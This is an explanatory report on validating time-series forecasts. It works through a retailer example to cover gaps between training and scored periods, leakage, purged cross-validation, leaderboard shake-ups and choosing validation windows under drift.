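# Validating time-series forecasts across a time gap, with test data in phases and noisy leaderboards

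## The forecasting problem: a gap, a test in phases and a visible score

Time-series forecasting is the prediction of later values of a quantity from its earlier values and anything else the forecaster knows at the time. Shops forecast sales this way, grid operators forecast electricity demand, and fishery managers forecast the next catch. Validation means estimating how large the errors will be before the true values arrive, usually to choose between models. For most machine-learning tasks, the routine method is to set aside some rows of data at random, train the model on the rest, and score it on the rows it has not seen. That works if the rows are independent draws from one unchanging source. Daily sales are not, because neighbouring days resemble each other and the shop had different customers, prices and rivals three years ago.

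Often the period to forecast starts some time after the last known value, and the forecasts are scored in successive parts. Until the end, the forecaster sees only the score from the first part, which covers a few days. Forecasting competitions create this situation deliberately, and most of the public evidence about it comes from them. But a retailer who tries out a new model for two weeks before trusting it for a season is in much the same position.

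### A timeline

Suppose a retailer has daily sales figures for days 1 to 1,000. These figures are the labels, meaning the true values that a model has to predict. The retailer's suppliers need four weeks' notice, so it runs a competition to forecast sales for the eight weeks from day 1,029 to day 1,084. While the competition is open, entrants see their scores on the first two weeks of this test period. The remaining six weeks decide the prize.

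| Days | Role | Distance from day 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | labelled sales | |
| 1,001 to 1,028 | gap, unused | 1 to 28 days |
| 1,029 to 1,042 | public phase (14 days) | 29 to 42 days |
| 1,043 to 1,084 | private phase (42 days) | 43 to 84 days |

The forecast origin is the moment when the forecaster commits to a forecast, using only data available by then. In the example it is the end of day 1,000. The horizon is the time from the origin to the predicted value, which here ranges from 29 to 84 days. Forecasting at different horizons is almost a different task. For example, sales on day 1,000 are a much better guide to sales on day 1,001 than on day 1,084. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, point out that short-term dynamics may dominate a forecast one step ahead, whereas trend and season may matter most 400 steps ahead.

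A gap is the unused time between the end of the training period and the start of the scored period, 28 days in the example. Suppliers' notice can cause a gap, and so can reporting delay, the time between an event and its true value becoming available for training. The fisheries manual chapter *Cross-Validation* describes a catch survey that takes time to process, so the forecaster has to predict more than one year beyond the last data point. If the retailer's accountants had needed four weeks to confirm each day's takings, a forecast made on day 1,028 could also have used sales only up to day 1,000, but the forecaster would have known the weather and prices of the intervening weeks.

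Delay also limits which training examples exist. A model that predicts 29 days ahead learns from pairs that match what the forecaster knew on some day with the sales 29 days later. In the retailer's data, the last complete pair starts on day 971, or on day 916 for a model that predicts 84 days ahead. *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation* (Li, 2026) gives the general rule that if a label becomes known H steps after its inputs, only pairs that began at t − H or earlier are usable at time t. Data pipelines lengthen the wait because metering, verification and processing delay the use of an observation as a label (Fentazi, Ameur and Ksentini, 2026, *Training on the Future*).

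### Ways of setting data aside

Picture the 1,000 labelled days as a strip of paper, with day 1 at the left.

A holdout is the most recent part of the available data, used to score a model trained only on earlier days. To imitate the competition, the retailer's analyst could train on days 1 to 916, skip days 917 to 944, and score the forecasts for days 945 to 1,000. The first 14 scored days would represent the public phase and the other 42 the private one.

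Walk-forward validation is a series of such holdouts with successively later origins. The analyst might use origins at days 804, 860 and 916, each time skipping 28 days and scoring the next 56, so that the scored pieces lie end to end. Some authors call this time-series cross-validation, rolling-origin evaluation or prequential evaluation. The training piece can grow with each origin (an expanding window) or keep its length by dropping the oldest days (a rolling window).

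Shuffled cross-validation randomly divides the 1,000 days into, say, five groups of 200 and scores each group with a model trained on the other four. Every day gets a score, and every model trains on 800 days. But a model tested on day 500 may have trained on days 499 and 501. Blocked cross-validation instead makes each group an unbroken stretch of 200 days. This keeps the neighbours of a day in the middle of a stretch out of the training data, but the model tested on days 401 to 600 still trains on days 601 to 1,000, which a real forecaster would not have had.

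Shuffling does more damage when rows are closer together in time. *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models*, a 2026 study of fuel use on a Canadian icebreaker, uses data recorded once a second. After shuffling, a test row usually has training rows from moments before and after it, so the error measures how well the model interpolates within conditions it was trained on. Even so, eight of the eleven earlier ship studies listed in the paper used only random splits.

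Li explains why no scheme can train on most of the data, score most of it and avoid training on the future. Let α be the share of the data in the smallest training set and β the share that receives a score. If all training days precede all scored days, α + β cannot exceed 1, so an analyst who wants scores for the last 300 of 1,000 days can train the earliest model on at most 700. Five-fold cross-validation reaches 0.8 + 1 = 1.8 by training on data from the future. The fold that scores days 1 to 200, for example, trains entirely on later days. The harm depends on how close those later days are to the scored ones, which also determines how wide a gap should be. On pure noise, where no model has any skill, Li's shuffled five-fold validation gave a correlation of 0.32 between forecast and outcome, while five contiguous blocks with the same amount of future data gave 0.004.

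### Public phase, private phase and leaderboard

Organisers of a forecasting competition usually take historical data and hide the last part. On Kaggle, the largest host of machine-learning competitions, entrants upload forecasts and soon see a score and a rank on a public leaderboard. That score uses only part of the test data, the public phase. A second score, computed on the rest (the private phase), stays hidden until the competition closes and then determines the final ranking. Hugging Face's *Understanding the leaderboard* describes the same arrangement on another platform. According to *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a study of Kaggle's records, the split is meant to reduce overfitting to a single visible test set.

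The leaderboard is therefore only a rough guide to the final ranking. It lists each entrant's best public score from all their attempts, measured on a part of the test data that does not count toward that ranking. Before the competition closes, each entrant chooses a few submissions for the final evaluation without seeing any private scores. The usual number is two, according to Packt, publisher of a handbook for competitors.

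Massaron and Banachewicz (2022) write in *The Kaggle Book* that Kaggle usually splits test data into public and private parts at random, but splits time-series tests by date. A random split suits unrelated photographs, because the public and private rows then differ only by chance. It would spoil a sales forecasting test. If the retailer scattered public and private rows over the same eight weeks, an entrant could raise every forecast by 3 per cent, see the public score improve, and infer that sales in the private rows were probably higher too. With a split by date, the entrant would learn about the level of sales on days 1,029 to 1,042 but nothing certain about the following six weeks, which is the position of a real forecaster.

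The drawback is that the public score measures a different and often easier task. The last day of the public phase is 42 days after the final label, while the last day of the private phase is 84 days after it. Competitors also don't always know where the division between public and private data lies. The organisers of a contest on building energy use, described in *The ASHRAE Great Energy Predictor III competition* (2020), told entrants that there was a division but not where it was.

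### Why the two scores differ

Competitors call the change in ranking between public and private scores a shake-up, and a team's fall in ranking a shake-down. Four things can make a final score differ from a public score.

Leakage from the future means that a model has used information that would not exist at the forecast origin. Even ordinary preprocessing can cause it. Smoothing or rescaling the whole series before splitting it lets later days influence earlier ones, as Hewamalage and colleagues warn. *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting* (2025) treats another case, in which cutting a series into overlapping windows before dividing them into training and test sets puts future values into the training set. Leakage mostly inflates the analyst's own validation score, but it can also affect the leaderboard. If the retailer's test file listed each morning's stock for the public days but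 not the private ones, an entrant could work out sales on the public days from the fall in stock, but would lose that advantage on day 1,043.

Fentazi and colleagues measured the effect of such errors on small correctors that adjust a trained model as true values come in. Under an older testing convention, a corrector could learn from the true values for a 24-step forecast one step after the forecast was issued, when 23 of them did not yet exist. On one standard benchmark, this let three simple correctors beat a forecast that just repeats the last observed value. When the researchers released the true values only after the whole forecast period had passed, all three did worse than that forecast. Across their tests, releasing the values too early inflated the apparent gains of simple correctors by up to 110 per cent.

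Drift is a change in the data themselves. If a competitor opens across the street on day 1,043, a model whose good public score reflected real forecasting skill can still forecast poorly afterwards.

Two equally good models can get very different scores over the 14-day public phase by chance alone, even if the underlying pattern stays the same. The phase contains only two Saturdays, and a single rainy weekend makes up a seventh of it, compared with a twenty-first of the private phase.

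Adaptive overfitting means fitting the chance features of one test set by repeatedly choosing models based on their scores on it. An entrant who submits 100 variants and keeps the best has partly picked the variant that happened to suit, say, a rainy weekend in the test period. This can happen even if the organisers never release the test labels. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) describes repeated score reports as a slow information leak. It gives the example of the ARC Prize, an abstract reasoning contest whose organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024.

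Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, wrote most of this down as a sum. Let L(S) be a model's average error on a first test set S, and L(D) its error over the whole source D from which S came. Let S′ and D′ be a second test set and its source. Then

L(S) − L(S′) = (L(S) − L(D)) + (L(D) − L(D′)) + (L(D′) − L(S′)).

The first bracket is the adaptivity gap, which is how much too low the error on S looks because someone tuned on S, though it also includes some luck. The middle bracket is the difference between the two sources, which in forecasting is drift. The last is sampling error, because nobody had tuned on S′. Leakage has no bracket of its own, so a leaking column that exists only in the public days would look like drift.

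With one model and two scores, the bracketed terms can't be separated, as Recht and colleagues say of the first two. They learned more by rescoring many models at once. They rebuilt the test sets of two widely used image benchmarks as faithfully as they could, and accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on one and 11 to 14 on the other. Sampling error on the larger new set was about one point, too little to explain the fall. Later models, which had had more opportunity to overfit, lost less accuracy than earlier ones, and the ranking hardly changed, which is evidence against heavy tuning as the cause. They concluded that the new images were slightly harder. A forecaster with a public phase of 14 days has far less test data than their thousands of images, so chance is much harder to rule out.

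The cause of a shake-up can't be identified from the ranking alone. A team that drops from 3rd place to 300th may have used a leaking column, been caught out by a new rival shop, had a lucky fortnight or tuned to the leaderboard. Drift can also leave the ranking unchanged, if an unexpected event worsens every model's private score by the same amount.

### Kinds of drift

Here x stands for the inputs (price, weekday, weather) and y for sales. Under covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs, P(x), changes while P(y | x), the distribution of sales given those inputs, stays the same. For example, the retailer discounts more often, but a 10 per cent discount still lifts sales as much as before. Under concept drift, P(y | x) changes. For example, after the rival opens, the same price on the same weekday brings in fewer customers. Both happen if the retailer discounts more often and shoppers,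 now used to discounts, respond less to each one.

*Evaluating machine learning models in non-standard settings* (Hornung, Nalenz and colleagues, 2023) uses "concept drift" for all of these, whereas *Tackling Time-Series Forecasting Generalization via Mitigating Concept Drift* (Zhao, Liu and Prakash, 2025) uses it only for a change in P(y | x), as this report does from here on. Hornung and colleagues doubt the common view that covariate shift is harmless because the relation the model has learnt still holds. A linear model can extend a truly linear relation to prices it has never seen, but a random forest, which averages many decision trees, predicts badly outside the range of its training data.

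Drift also follows different patterns over time. It is abrupt when the rival opens on a particular day, gradual when customers move to online shopping over a year, and recurring when December demand returns each year. Recurring drift is the easiest to handle if the labelled data include an earlier December.

Whether entrants can notice a change depends on when it happens. If the rival opens on day 990, the last labels show its effect faintly. If it opens on day 1,015, during the gap, it affects both the public and private phases, and a poor public score is the first warning. If it opens after day 1,042, no score that the entrants can see will reflect it.

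### What kinds of evidence there are

Mathematical proofs show what follows from stated assumptions. Li's inequality holds for any data, but results on the size of an error usually need assumptions about drift that nobody can check in advance. In a simulation, the researcher knows the true future error and can change one thing at a time, but the simulated drift may be unrealistic. Experiments on real series include real drift but give the researcher less control. Records of many competitions show how often public and private rankings differ, but seldom why. Case reports on single competitions examine causes, but each covers only one period, and competitors often write them after they know who won. Scoring forecasts live, as the future arrives, comes closest to actual use. It makes leakage of future values impossible, as *The future of forecasting competitions* (2021) notes, and *The M6 forecasting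 competition* (2023), by the organisers of a year-long financial contest, called for more live scoring in place of concealed historical data. Live scoring is also slow, and one run still samples only one possible future.

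## What a gap between training and validation does

A gap of unused days between the training days and the scored days can serve either of two purposes. It can keep information about the scored days out of the training rows, or it can make the model as old during validation as it will be in real use. These purposes call for different gap lengths. To prevent leakage, the gap has to cover the horizon, the reporting delay and, in some schemes, the time over which neighbouring days remain similar. To imitate real use, it has to match the gap the model will face there. The retailer's competition skips 28 days, so the retailer's validation should too. Advice for or against gaps often addresses only one of these purposes.

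### Labels that do not exist yet

Suppose a shop forecasts its sales seven days ahead, and its accounts take two days to close. With a horizon of h days and a reporting delay of d days, a training row with origin s has the sales of day s + h as its label, and the shop learns that figure on day s + h + d. A model that the shop trains at origin t can therefore use the row only if

s + h + d ≤ t.

With h = 7, d = 2 and t = 500, the last usable row has origin 491.

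| Row's origin | Day it predicts | Day the true value arrives | Usable on day 500? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 490 | 497 | 499 | yes |
| 491 | 498 | 500 | yes |
| 492 | 499 | 501 | no |
| 499 | 506 | 508 | no |

The rule removes h + d − 1 rows, here the eight with origins 492 to 499. Li includes the delay in the horizon H and asks for "a gap of H" in walk-forward validation, measured from the last training origin to the first test origin, which leaves H − 1 rows in between. *4Cast Lab* (2026), which describes an open-source forecasting app, counts the rows themselves, so it gives the gap as h − 1. The app removes these rows only if the user enters that number, so someone who accepts the default settings for a longer horizon trains on values that nobody had yet observed.

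If one model makes forecasts from many origins, say days 500 to 555, it can only train on data available by day 500, the first origin. Retraining every day adds one usable row each day.

Sorting rows by the wrong date can easily break the rule. Suppose the retailer's analyst sorts them by origin and trains on every row up to day 916. The row with origin 916 and a horizon of 29 days has the sales of day 945 as its label, and day 945 is the first day the analyst means to score. With a horizon of 84 days, the label is the sales of day 1,000. Sorting by the predicted day and cutting at day 916 keeps those sales out of the training data. The last usable origin is then day 887 for forecasts 29 days ahead and day 832 for those 84 days ahead.

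### Removing neighbours in cross-validation

In a walk-forward scheme, the label rule is enough to keep the future out of training. Cross-validation also trains on days after the scored ones, and training rows on either side of the scored days can inflate the score even if every label is already known. López de Prado (2017) explains why in *The 7 Reasons Most Machine Learning Funds Fail*. Inputs such as moving averages hardly change from one day to the next, and labels that cover several days overlap, so a model trained on day t tends to get day t + 1 right even if the inputs have no predictive value. In a later book chapter, *Cross-Validation in Finance* (2018), he adds that using cross-validation to tune a model's settings contributes to overfitting.

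Well before that, in 1994, Burman, Chow and Nolan proposed h-block cross-validation, which scores one row at a time and leaves the h rows on each side of it out of training. Here h is a number of rows, not the forecast horizon. Zheng (2019), in *hv-Block Cross Validation is not a BIBD*, records two views on how to choose h. Some statisticians let h shrink towards zero as a share of the series as the series grows, while Burman and colleagues required it to stay a fixed share, below one half.

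*Consistent cross-validatory model-selection for dependent data* (Racine, 2000) shows that h-block does not reliably pick the best model, however long the series becomes, and leans towards models larger than they need to be. Racine's remedy, hv-block cross-validation, scores 2v + 1 consecutive rows at a time and still removes h rows on each side. It works only if the scored stretch becomes much longer than the training data. With 1,000 rows, h = 7 and v = 400, scoring a stretch of 801 rows in the middle of the series leaves 185 for training, which few forecasters would accept.

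Racine's simulations favoured hv-block on long series, but his theoretical argument fails. He borrowed a proof that requires every row to appear in equally many test sets, and every pair of rows to appear together equally often. Zheng showed that hv-block meets neither condition. With ten rows and test sets of five, the fifth row appears in five test sets, the first row appears in one, and the first and last rows never appear together. It is therefore an open question whether hv-block settles on the right model as data accumulate. Of 64 later papers that Zheng checked, none had noticed the mistake and ten repeated it.

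López de Prado's two devices, purging and the embargo, start from the labels. Suppose the label for day s is the change in a share price from day s to day s + 7, and the analyst scores days 401 to 600 out of 1,000. The scored labels then cover days 401 to 607. Purging removes each training row whose label overlaps a scored label, whether it starts inside the scored label's span, ends inside it or covers all of it. That takes out days 394 to 400 and 601 to 607. (Day 394 goes because its label ends on the same price with which the first scored label begins.)

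The embargo removes further rows only after the scored block. Training labels that ended before the block began contain only what a forecaster on day 401 could have known, but the inputs of rows just after the block include data from it. López de Prado suggests an embargo of about 1 per cent of the series, here ten days, which also removes days 608 to 617.

For a scored stretch in the middle of 1,000 rows, the schemes compare as follows.

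| Scheme | Rows scored at once | Removed before | Removed after | Left for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h-block, h = 7 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 985 |
| hv-block, h = 7, v = 28 | 57 | 7 | 7 | 929 |
| Purged five-fold, 7-day labels | 200 | 7 | 7 | 786 |
| Purged five-fold with 10-day embargo | 200 | 7 | 17 | 776 |

Folds at the ends of the series lose fewer training rows because they have training data on only one side. For example, the fold that scores days 801 to 1,000 trains on 793 days.

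The number of rows to remove depends on how fast the dependence fades. If daily price changes are independent, two seven-day changes that start three days apart share four of their seven daily changes, so their correlation is 4/7, or about 0.57. If they start seven days apart, the correlation is zero. The leak also shrank with distance in Li's pure-noise experiment, which used 20-day labels. A model that copies the label of the most similar training row scored a false correlation of 0.34 when it could use adjacent days, 0.07 with four days excluded on each side, 0.01 with ten, and zero with fourteen.

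Li also proves that if every loss lies between −M and M, the bias from training on later rows is at most 2M × b(δ). Here δ is the distance from the scored row to the nearest later training row, and b(δ), between 0 and 1, measures how strongly stretches of the series δ days apart depend on each other. The bound is the same however many later training rows there are. If the dependence decays exponentially with a time scale of five days, a distance of 15 days reduces it by a factor of about 20.

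Li therefore recommends a gap equal to the label's horizon plus two or three times the time scale of the dependence measured in the data. This is a better guide than a fixed 1 per cent. In the share-price example, if one input is a 28-day average, its value on day 618, the first training row after the embargo, still includes ten of the scored days. These schemes discard more training rows as the horizon grows. With an 84-day label and a ten-day embargo, a middle fold loses 178 of its 800 training rows.

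Leaving a gap does not make cross-validation resemble forecasting. *Learning Financial Networks with High-frequency Trade Data* (2022) purges five days on each side of every test interval because its inputs and labels both look back over several days. The paper acknowledges that the model is still sometimes tested on days earlier than its training data, and for some analyses it uses a single split with the test period last. Li makes the same point about drift. A model trained on data from after the scored period has already seen that period's conditions, which a deployed model never will, and widening the embargo does not prevent this.

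### Folds that imitate the competition

A gap can also make validation resemble the real forecast. Hornung and colleagues conclude from several kinds of awkward data that the scored data in each fold should resemble the new observations the model will meet, and the training data should resemble the data used to fit the final model. The retailer's holdout, with training data up to day 916, already follows this principle. Moving the training cutoff and the scored period back by the same number of days gives an earlier fold with the same timing.

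| | Last label used | Skipped days | Stands for the public phase | Stands for the private phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier fold | day 860 | 861 to 888 | 889 to 902 | 903 to 944 |
| Later fold | day 916 | 917 to 944 | 945 to 958 | 959 to 1,000 |
| Competition | day 1,000 | 1,001 to 1,028 | 1,029 to 1,042 | 1,043 to 1,084 |

In every row of the table, the scored days are 29 to 84 days after the last label. The earlier fold is 56 days before the later one, a whole number of weeks, so the weekdays match too. The earlier fold scores days 917 to 944, which the later fold skips, so their labels are still used. Scoring the two stretches separately shows how much worse the forecasts get further ahead.

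Vollmer, Glampson and colleagues (2020), in *A unified machine learning approach to time series forecasting*, tested forecasts for two London emergency departments one, three and seven days ahead, because those forecasts would give the hospitals time to hire agency staff or cancel planned operations. Each test was a single day that came one, three or seven days after the end of a training window, and the window moved forward through the last 730 days of data. In this case, the errors were about the same size at all three distances.

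#### Inputs from the skipped days

The skipped days have to be left out of the model's inputs as well as its training labels. Many sales models use the sales from the same weekday a week earlier. For a forecast of day 945, that is day 938, which lies in the gap. The analyst's file contains the real figure for that day, and ordinary code will use it. The validation score then measures forecasts made with the previous week's sales, while the competition forecast for day 1,029 has to be made without the sales for day 1,022.

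The most recent matching weekday that the model may use for day 945 is day 910, which is 35 days earlier. For day 1,000 it is day 916, 84 days earlier. The distances are the same in the competition, where the forecast for day 1,029 can use day 994 and the forecast for day 1,084 can use day 1,000. Likewise, "mean sales over the last 28 days" has to mean days 889 to 916 for every forecast in the later fold. The analyst should build the inputs of the training rows with the same distances, or the model will learn to rely on recent figures that it won't have when it forecasts.

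There are several ways to do this. A single model can use only sales at least 84 days old, which is simple but ignores more recent sales that are available for forecasting the nearer days. Eight models, one for each week of the test period, can each use the latest available sales from the same weekday, which are 35 days old for the first week and 84 for the last. Or a model that predicts one day ahead can use its own forecasts as inputs for the days it hasn't seen. Lukoševičius and Uselis (2020), in *Efficient Implementations of Echo State Network Cross-Validation*, warn that errors build up with this last method and forecasts can diverge. They advise making the validation period as long as the real test period, or slightly longer.

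Which inputs a fold should hide depends on the reason for the gap. If the gap exists because suppliers need notice, the fold must hide the weather for days 917 to 944 as well as the sales. If it exists because the accounts arrive late, the fold should hide only the sales.

A model can also be older than its inputs. A shop might refit its model once a quarter but feed it the previous day's sales every morning. By the end of the quarter, the model is three months old but its inputs are one day old. A validation fold for that shop should train on labels up to a cut-off and then score the next three months, letting each forecast use sales up to the day before. Hiding the sales between the cut-off and the forecast would make validation harder than the shop's actual forecasting task.

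#### The final refit

Validation chooses a model's settings, such as how many trees to grow. The analyst then trains a new model with those settings on all the labelled data, up to day 1,000, and forecasts days 1,029 to 1,084. No labelled days need to be dropped, because the 28 unlabelled days already form the gap, and the first forecast falls 29 days after the last label, as in validation. Dropping days 973 to 1,000 from the refit "to keep the gap" would put the first forecast 57 days after the last label, a distance no fold has tested.

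Skipping the refit is worse because the model from the later fold was trained on labels only up to day 916, so its forecast for day 1,029 would be 113 days past its last label. For the model from the earlier fold, the distance would be 169 days. Lukoševičius and Uselis list three options, which are retraining on all the data, averaging the models from all folds, and keeping the best one. They caution that with retraining, the best settings for a shorter series may no longer be best for a longer one. That risk is small here because the retailer's refit adds 84 days to a series of 916, but it grows when the folds train on only half the data.

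### The case against a gap

Lukoševičius and Uselis argue against leaving a gap, at least in their setting. They predict the data that directly follows the training data, using echo state networks, a type of neural network that keeps its internal connections fixed at random values and trains only the output layer. They object that a gap leaves less data for training and validation, and that it does not remove the dependence anyway if the source of the data is changing. They also argue that the last days before the forecast are probably the most like the days to be forecast, so the model should train on them, and validation should likewise start right where training stops.

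The share of data lost to a gap ranges from trivial to serious. Li's limit on the training share plus the scored share, α + β ≤ 1, tightens to α + β ≤ 1 − 28/1,000 when the retailer leaves its gap, a loss of 2.8 per cent. The later fold meets that limit exactly, with 0.916 + 0.056 = 0.972. *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026) removes far more, 140 trading days before each validation block and another 140 before each test block, though the blocks are only 126 days long. In the smallest fold the two gaps take up 280 of 1,288 days, more than a fifth. The forecasts look at most 20 days ahead. The gap is much longer because it is meant to exceed the whole span of information that a single training label can touch, and the horizon is only one of the three terms that add up to that span.

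Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019), in *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, describe a variant of walk-forward validation that skips a whole block between training and test to make the two more independent. Five blocks of 200 days put a 200-day gap before even one-step-ahead forecasts. The number of blocks, which the analyst picks for convenience, therefore determines how old the model is when it forecasts. They also warn that a related method, which removes every training row close in time to any row in a shuffled test fold, can leave too little data to fit the model well.

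A more basic objection to making training and test data independent is that they are not independent in a real forecast. Tomorrow's sales resemble today's, which the shop already knows, and a good model uses them. *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data* (2019) shows that ordinary cross-validation gives an unbiased error estimate if the scored fold relates to its training data in the same way as the future data will. It finds that many uses meet this condition and need no distance between folds, although h-blocking is often recommended anyway. In forecasting, shuffled or blocked folds fail the condition because they put later days into training. A walk-forward fold with the right timing comes much closer to meeting it, and drift is then the main remaining reason it might fail.

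Lukoševičius and Uselis also tried both versions, with gaps as long as the validation period, and got mixed results. On monthly US unemployment, for example, a gap cut the test error of one variant from 1.27 to 0.69 but raised that of another from 1.87 to 2.00. They recommend neither for nor against gaps. However, their test period always followed the labelled data directly, so a gap before the validation period could only make validation less like the test. They note that gaps might help more in a different application. The retailer has a different application, because its suppliers need four weeks and a forecast for day 1,001 would come too late to use.

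Leaving no gap is right when the test period starts the day after the last label. A shop that closes its accounts every evening and forecasts the coming week should train on labels up to day 500 and score days 501 to 507. The training labels still can't come from the week to be scored, so for a model that predicts seven days ahead in a single step, the last training row has origin 493. Lukoševičius and Uselis could treat this as a minor matter because the output layer of their network has no memory and no information about later targets leaks back across the cut.

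A gap is appropriate whenever there is one in real use, and it should then be the same length. It is also appropriate in cross-validation with training data on both sides of the validation period, where its length should depend on the labels and the dependence in the data. Walk-forward validation needs an extra gap for independence only if the forecaster wants to know something other than the error on the next stretch of time. For instance, someone deciding whether to sell a forecasting model to shops that will install it at unknown dates may want its error on a period that has little to do with the training data. The similarity between day 1,000 and day 1,001 then makes the error look too low, and a gap longer than that similarity lasts gives a fairer estimate.

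## What past errors can say about the future under drift

A validation fold can match the timing of the real forecast and still mislead, because it scores a past period and the data may have changed since. Under drift, a model's errors last month are usually a better guide to next month than its errors two years ago. But a month has only about 30 days, so one unusual week can shift the average error substantially. Averaging over a longer period gives a steadier estimate, but one that reflects older conditions. *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Han, Huang and Wang, 2024) expresses this trade-off in a formula and gives an algorithm that chooses how far back to look.

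### Drift error and sampling error

The loss is the penalty for a forecast, such as its squared error. Let μ_j be a model's expected loss in period j, the average over everything that could have happened in that period. The forecaster wants μ_t, the expected loss in the latest period t, but has only the losses that actually occurred. The natural estimate is the average of all losses from the last k periods, written m_k. If those periods contain n_k losses (at least two), then with probability at least 1 − δ

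|m_k − μ_t| ≤ φ(k) + ψ(k), where

φ(k) = the largest |μ_j − μ_t| among the last k periods,

ψ(k) = σ_k √(2 ln(2/δ) / n_k) + 2M ln(2/δ) / (3n_k).

Here σ_k² is the average variance of the losses in the window and M is the width of the range of possible losses. The drift part, φ, never decreases as the window gets longer, because the maximum is then over more periods. The sampling part, ψ, shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n_k.

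The proof assumes a model that isn't retrained between periods, a bounded loss and independent batches of data. The losses must also come from rows the model did not train on. A model trained up to day 860 and scored from day 889 onwards meets these requirements for the model and its losses. The retailer's final refit on all 1,000 days doesn't, because it leaves no unseen rows to score. The bound on the loss matters less, since Han and colleagues note that a loss with only rare extreme values adds an extra logarithmic factor. Independence is the hardest assumption to defend for daily sales. A hot week affects seven days together, so the true sampling error is larger than ψ.

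### Letting the data choose the window

Nobody can minimise φ(k) + ψ(k) directly, because φ depends on the unknown expected losses. The algorithm replaces both parts with estimates.

1. For each window length k, compute the average loss and its sample variance, and from these a slightly enlarged version of ψ(k).
2. Compare window k with every shorter window i. Take the distance between the two averages and subtract the sampling parts of both. If the result is negative, set it to zero.
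3. Use the largest of these results as the estimate of φ(k). It is the part of the disagreement that chance can't easily explain.
4. Pick the window with the smallest sum of the two estimates, and report its average loss.

Here is an invented example with three windows.

| Window | Average loss | Sampling part | Estimated drift part | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 0.20 | 0.0500 | 0 | 0.0500 |
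| 40 days | 0.21 | 0.0250 | 0 | 0.0250 |
| 160 days | 0.30 | 0.0125 | 0.0525 | 0.0650 |

The averages for 10 and 40 days differ by 0.01, well within the 0.075 that chance could explain. The averages for 40 and 160 days differ by 0.09, of which chance could explain only 0.0375. The remaining 0.0525 is evidence of drift, so the algorithm picks 40 days.

Han and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the error of the chosen window is at most a logarithmic factor times the smallest value of φ(k) + ψ(k) over all windows k. If the loss jumped K periods ago and has been steady since, the algorithm does about as well as a forecaster who knew the date of the jump.

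The same algorithm can choose between two models if it is run on the difference between their losses in each row. Anything that adds the same amount to both losses cancels out, so two models can be easy to rank even when their errors are hard to predict. A knockout tournament extends this to m models with m − 1 comparisons.

In tests on real data, the algorithm came close to the best fixed window but did not beat it. On 16 years of apartment sales in Dubai, where prices changed abruptly, its squared error was 0.071, compared with 0.069 for always validating on the last four months and 0.095 for using the whole history. On the weekly share of machine-learning preprints about deep learning, which drifts slowly, the best fixed window was 64 weeks. Its error was 0.0017, compared with 0.0024 for the algorithm and 0.0067 for the latest week alone. The best window was 4 periods long in the first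 case and 64 in the second, and a forecaster would not have known either length beforehand.

### Steady drift, with and without a gap

Suppose the expected loss moves by at most D from one day to the next, and each day supplies one loss. Leaving out constants and logarithms, Han and colleagues' bound becomes (k − 1)D + 1/√k. This measures losses in units in which a single day's loss has a random error of about 1. Their target is the latest day with labels. For the day after it, the oldest loss in the window is k days away, so the sum to minimise is

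kD + 1/√k.

Its derivative, D − 1/(2k^(3/2)), is zero at k = (1/(2D))^(2/3). With D = 0.001 this is 500^(2/3), or about 63 days.

| Window k | Drift part, kD | Sampling part, 1/√k | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.007 | 0.378 | 0.385 |
| 28 | 0.028 | 0.189 | 0.217 |
| 63 | 0.063 | 0.126 | 0.189 |
| 250 | 0.250 | 0.063 | 0.313 |

If drift were eight times as fast, the best window would be a quarter as long, about 16 days, and the sum would double to 0.38. The algorithm achieves the same rate without knowing D. The 63-day window is only a rough guide, because kD treats every loss in the window as if it were as old as the oldest. Using the average age instead gives a best window of 100 days.

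Han and colleagues do not consider a gap, so the next step is this report's own extension of their example. With 28 unused days, the first scored day moves from day 1,001 to day 1,029. The expected loss can move by another D on each of those days, and the sum becomes

kD + 1/√k + 28D.

The new term does not contain k, so the best window is still 63 days, but the limit on the error rises by 0.028, from 0.189 to 0.217. More data can shrink the first two terms. A chain with thousands of similar shops could measure the loss on day 1,000 almost exactly from that day alone. The 0.028 would remain, because the loss could rise or fall by 0.001 a day after day 1,001, and the first 1,000 days would look the same in both cases. By day 1,084, the last day of the private phase, the extra term has grown to 0.083. These are upper limits, and if the loss stays constant, the gap adds no error.

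*Theory and Algorithms for Forecasting Time Series* (Kuznetsov and Mohri, 2018) reaches a similar division without assuming independent periods. Its bound includes a term called the discrepancy, the most by which any candidate model's expected future loss can exceed a weighted average of its expected past losses. The discrepancy splits into two parts. The first compares the last few periods with the rest of the past, and a forecaster can estimate it. The second compares the future with the last few periods, and Kuznetsov and Mohri have to assume that it is small. The lag between the last observation and the target can be any length, and it affects only the second part.

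### Weighting the folds

Forecasters who tune settings usually retrain the model in every fold, which breaks the fixed-model assumption. *Fold Weighting for Cross-Validation Under Continuous Distributional Drift* (Baranovski, 2026) analyses that case for a model that goes into use s periods after the last data. Each fold k gets a weight w_k, and the weights sum to one. All but one of the drift terms in the resulting bound are weighted averages over the folds, so they shrink as weight moves to recent folds. The noise term is proportional to √(Σ w_k²), which is 1/√K for K equally weighted folds and 1 for a single fold. With 16 folds, using only the latest makes this term four times as large as weighting them equally. The remaining drift term, the distance from the final training window to the date of use, doesn't depend on the weights. It grows with s, so reweighting the folds can't remove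 the effect of a gap either.

Baranovski then tested the weights on two long records, choosing each time between five simple models that used one characteristic each. In US earnings from 1975 to 2025, the best single predictor of pay was sex until 1982 and education from 1983. With 2,000 workers a year, using only the latest fold led to the earliest switch to education, while equal weights did not switch until 1990. With 100 workers a year or fewer, the latest fold was too noisy and did three to four times worse than weights that halved every five years. In US flight delays, other predictors overtook departure hour for a month or two at a time. With at least 250 flights a month, equal weights did best and the latest fold did worst, because it switched models in response to changes that did not last.

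The formula is a guide only to direction, not size. In both records, its noise terms alone were about 200 times as large as the loss that poor choices caused.

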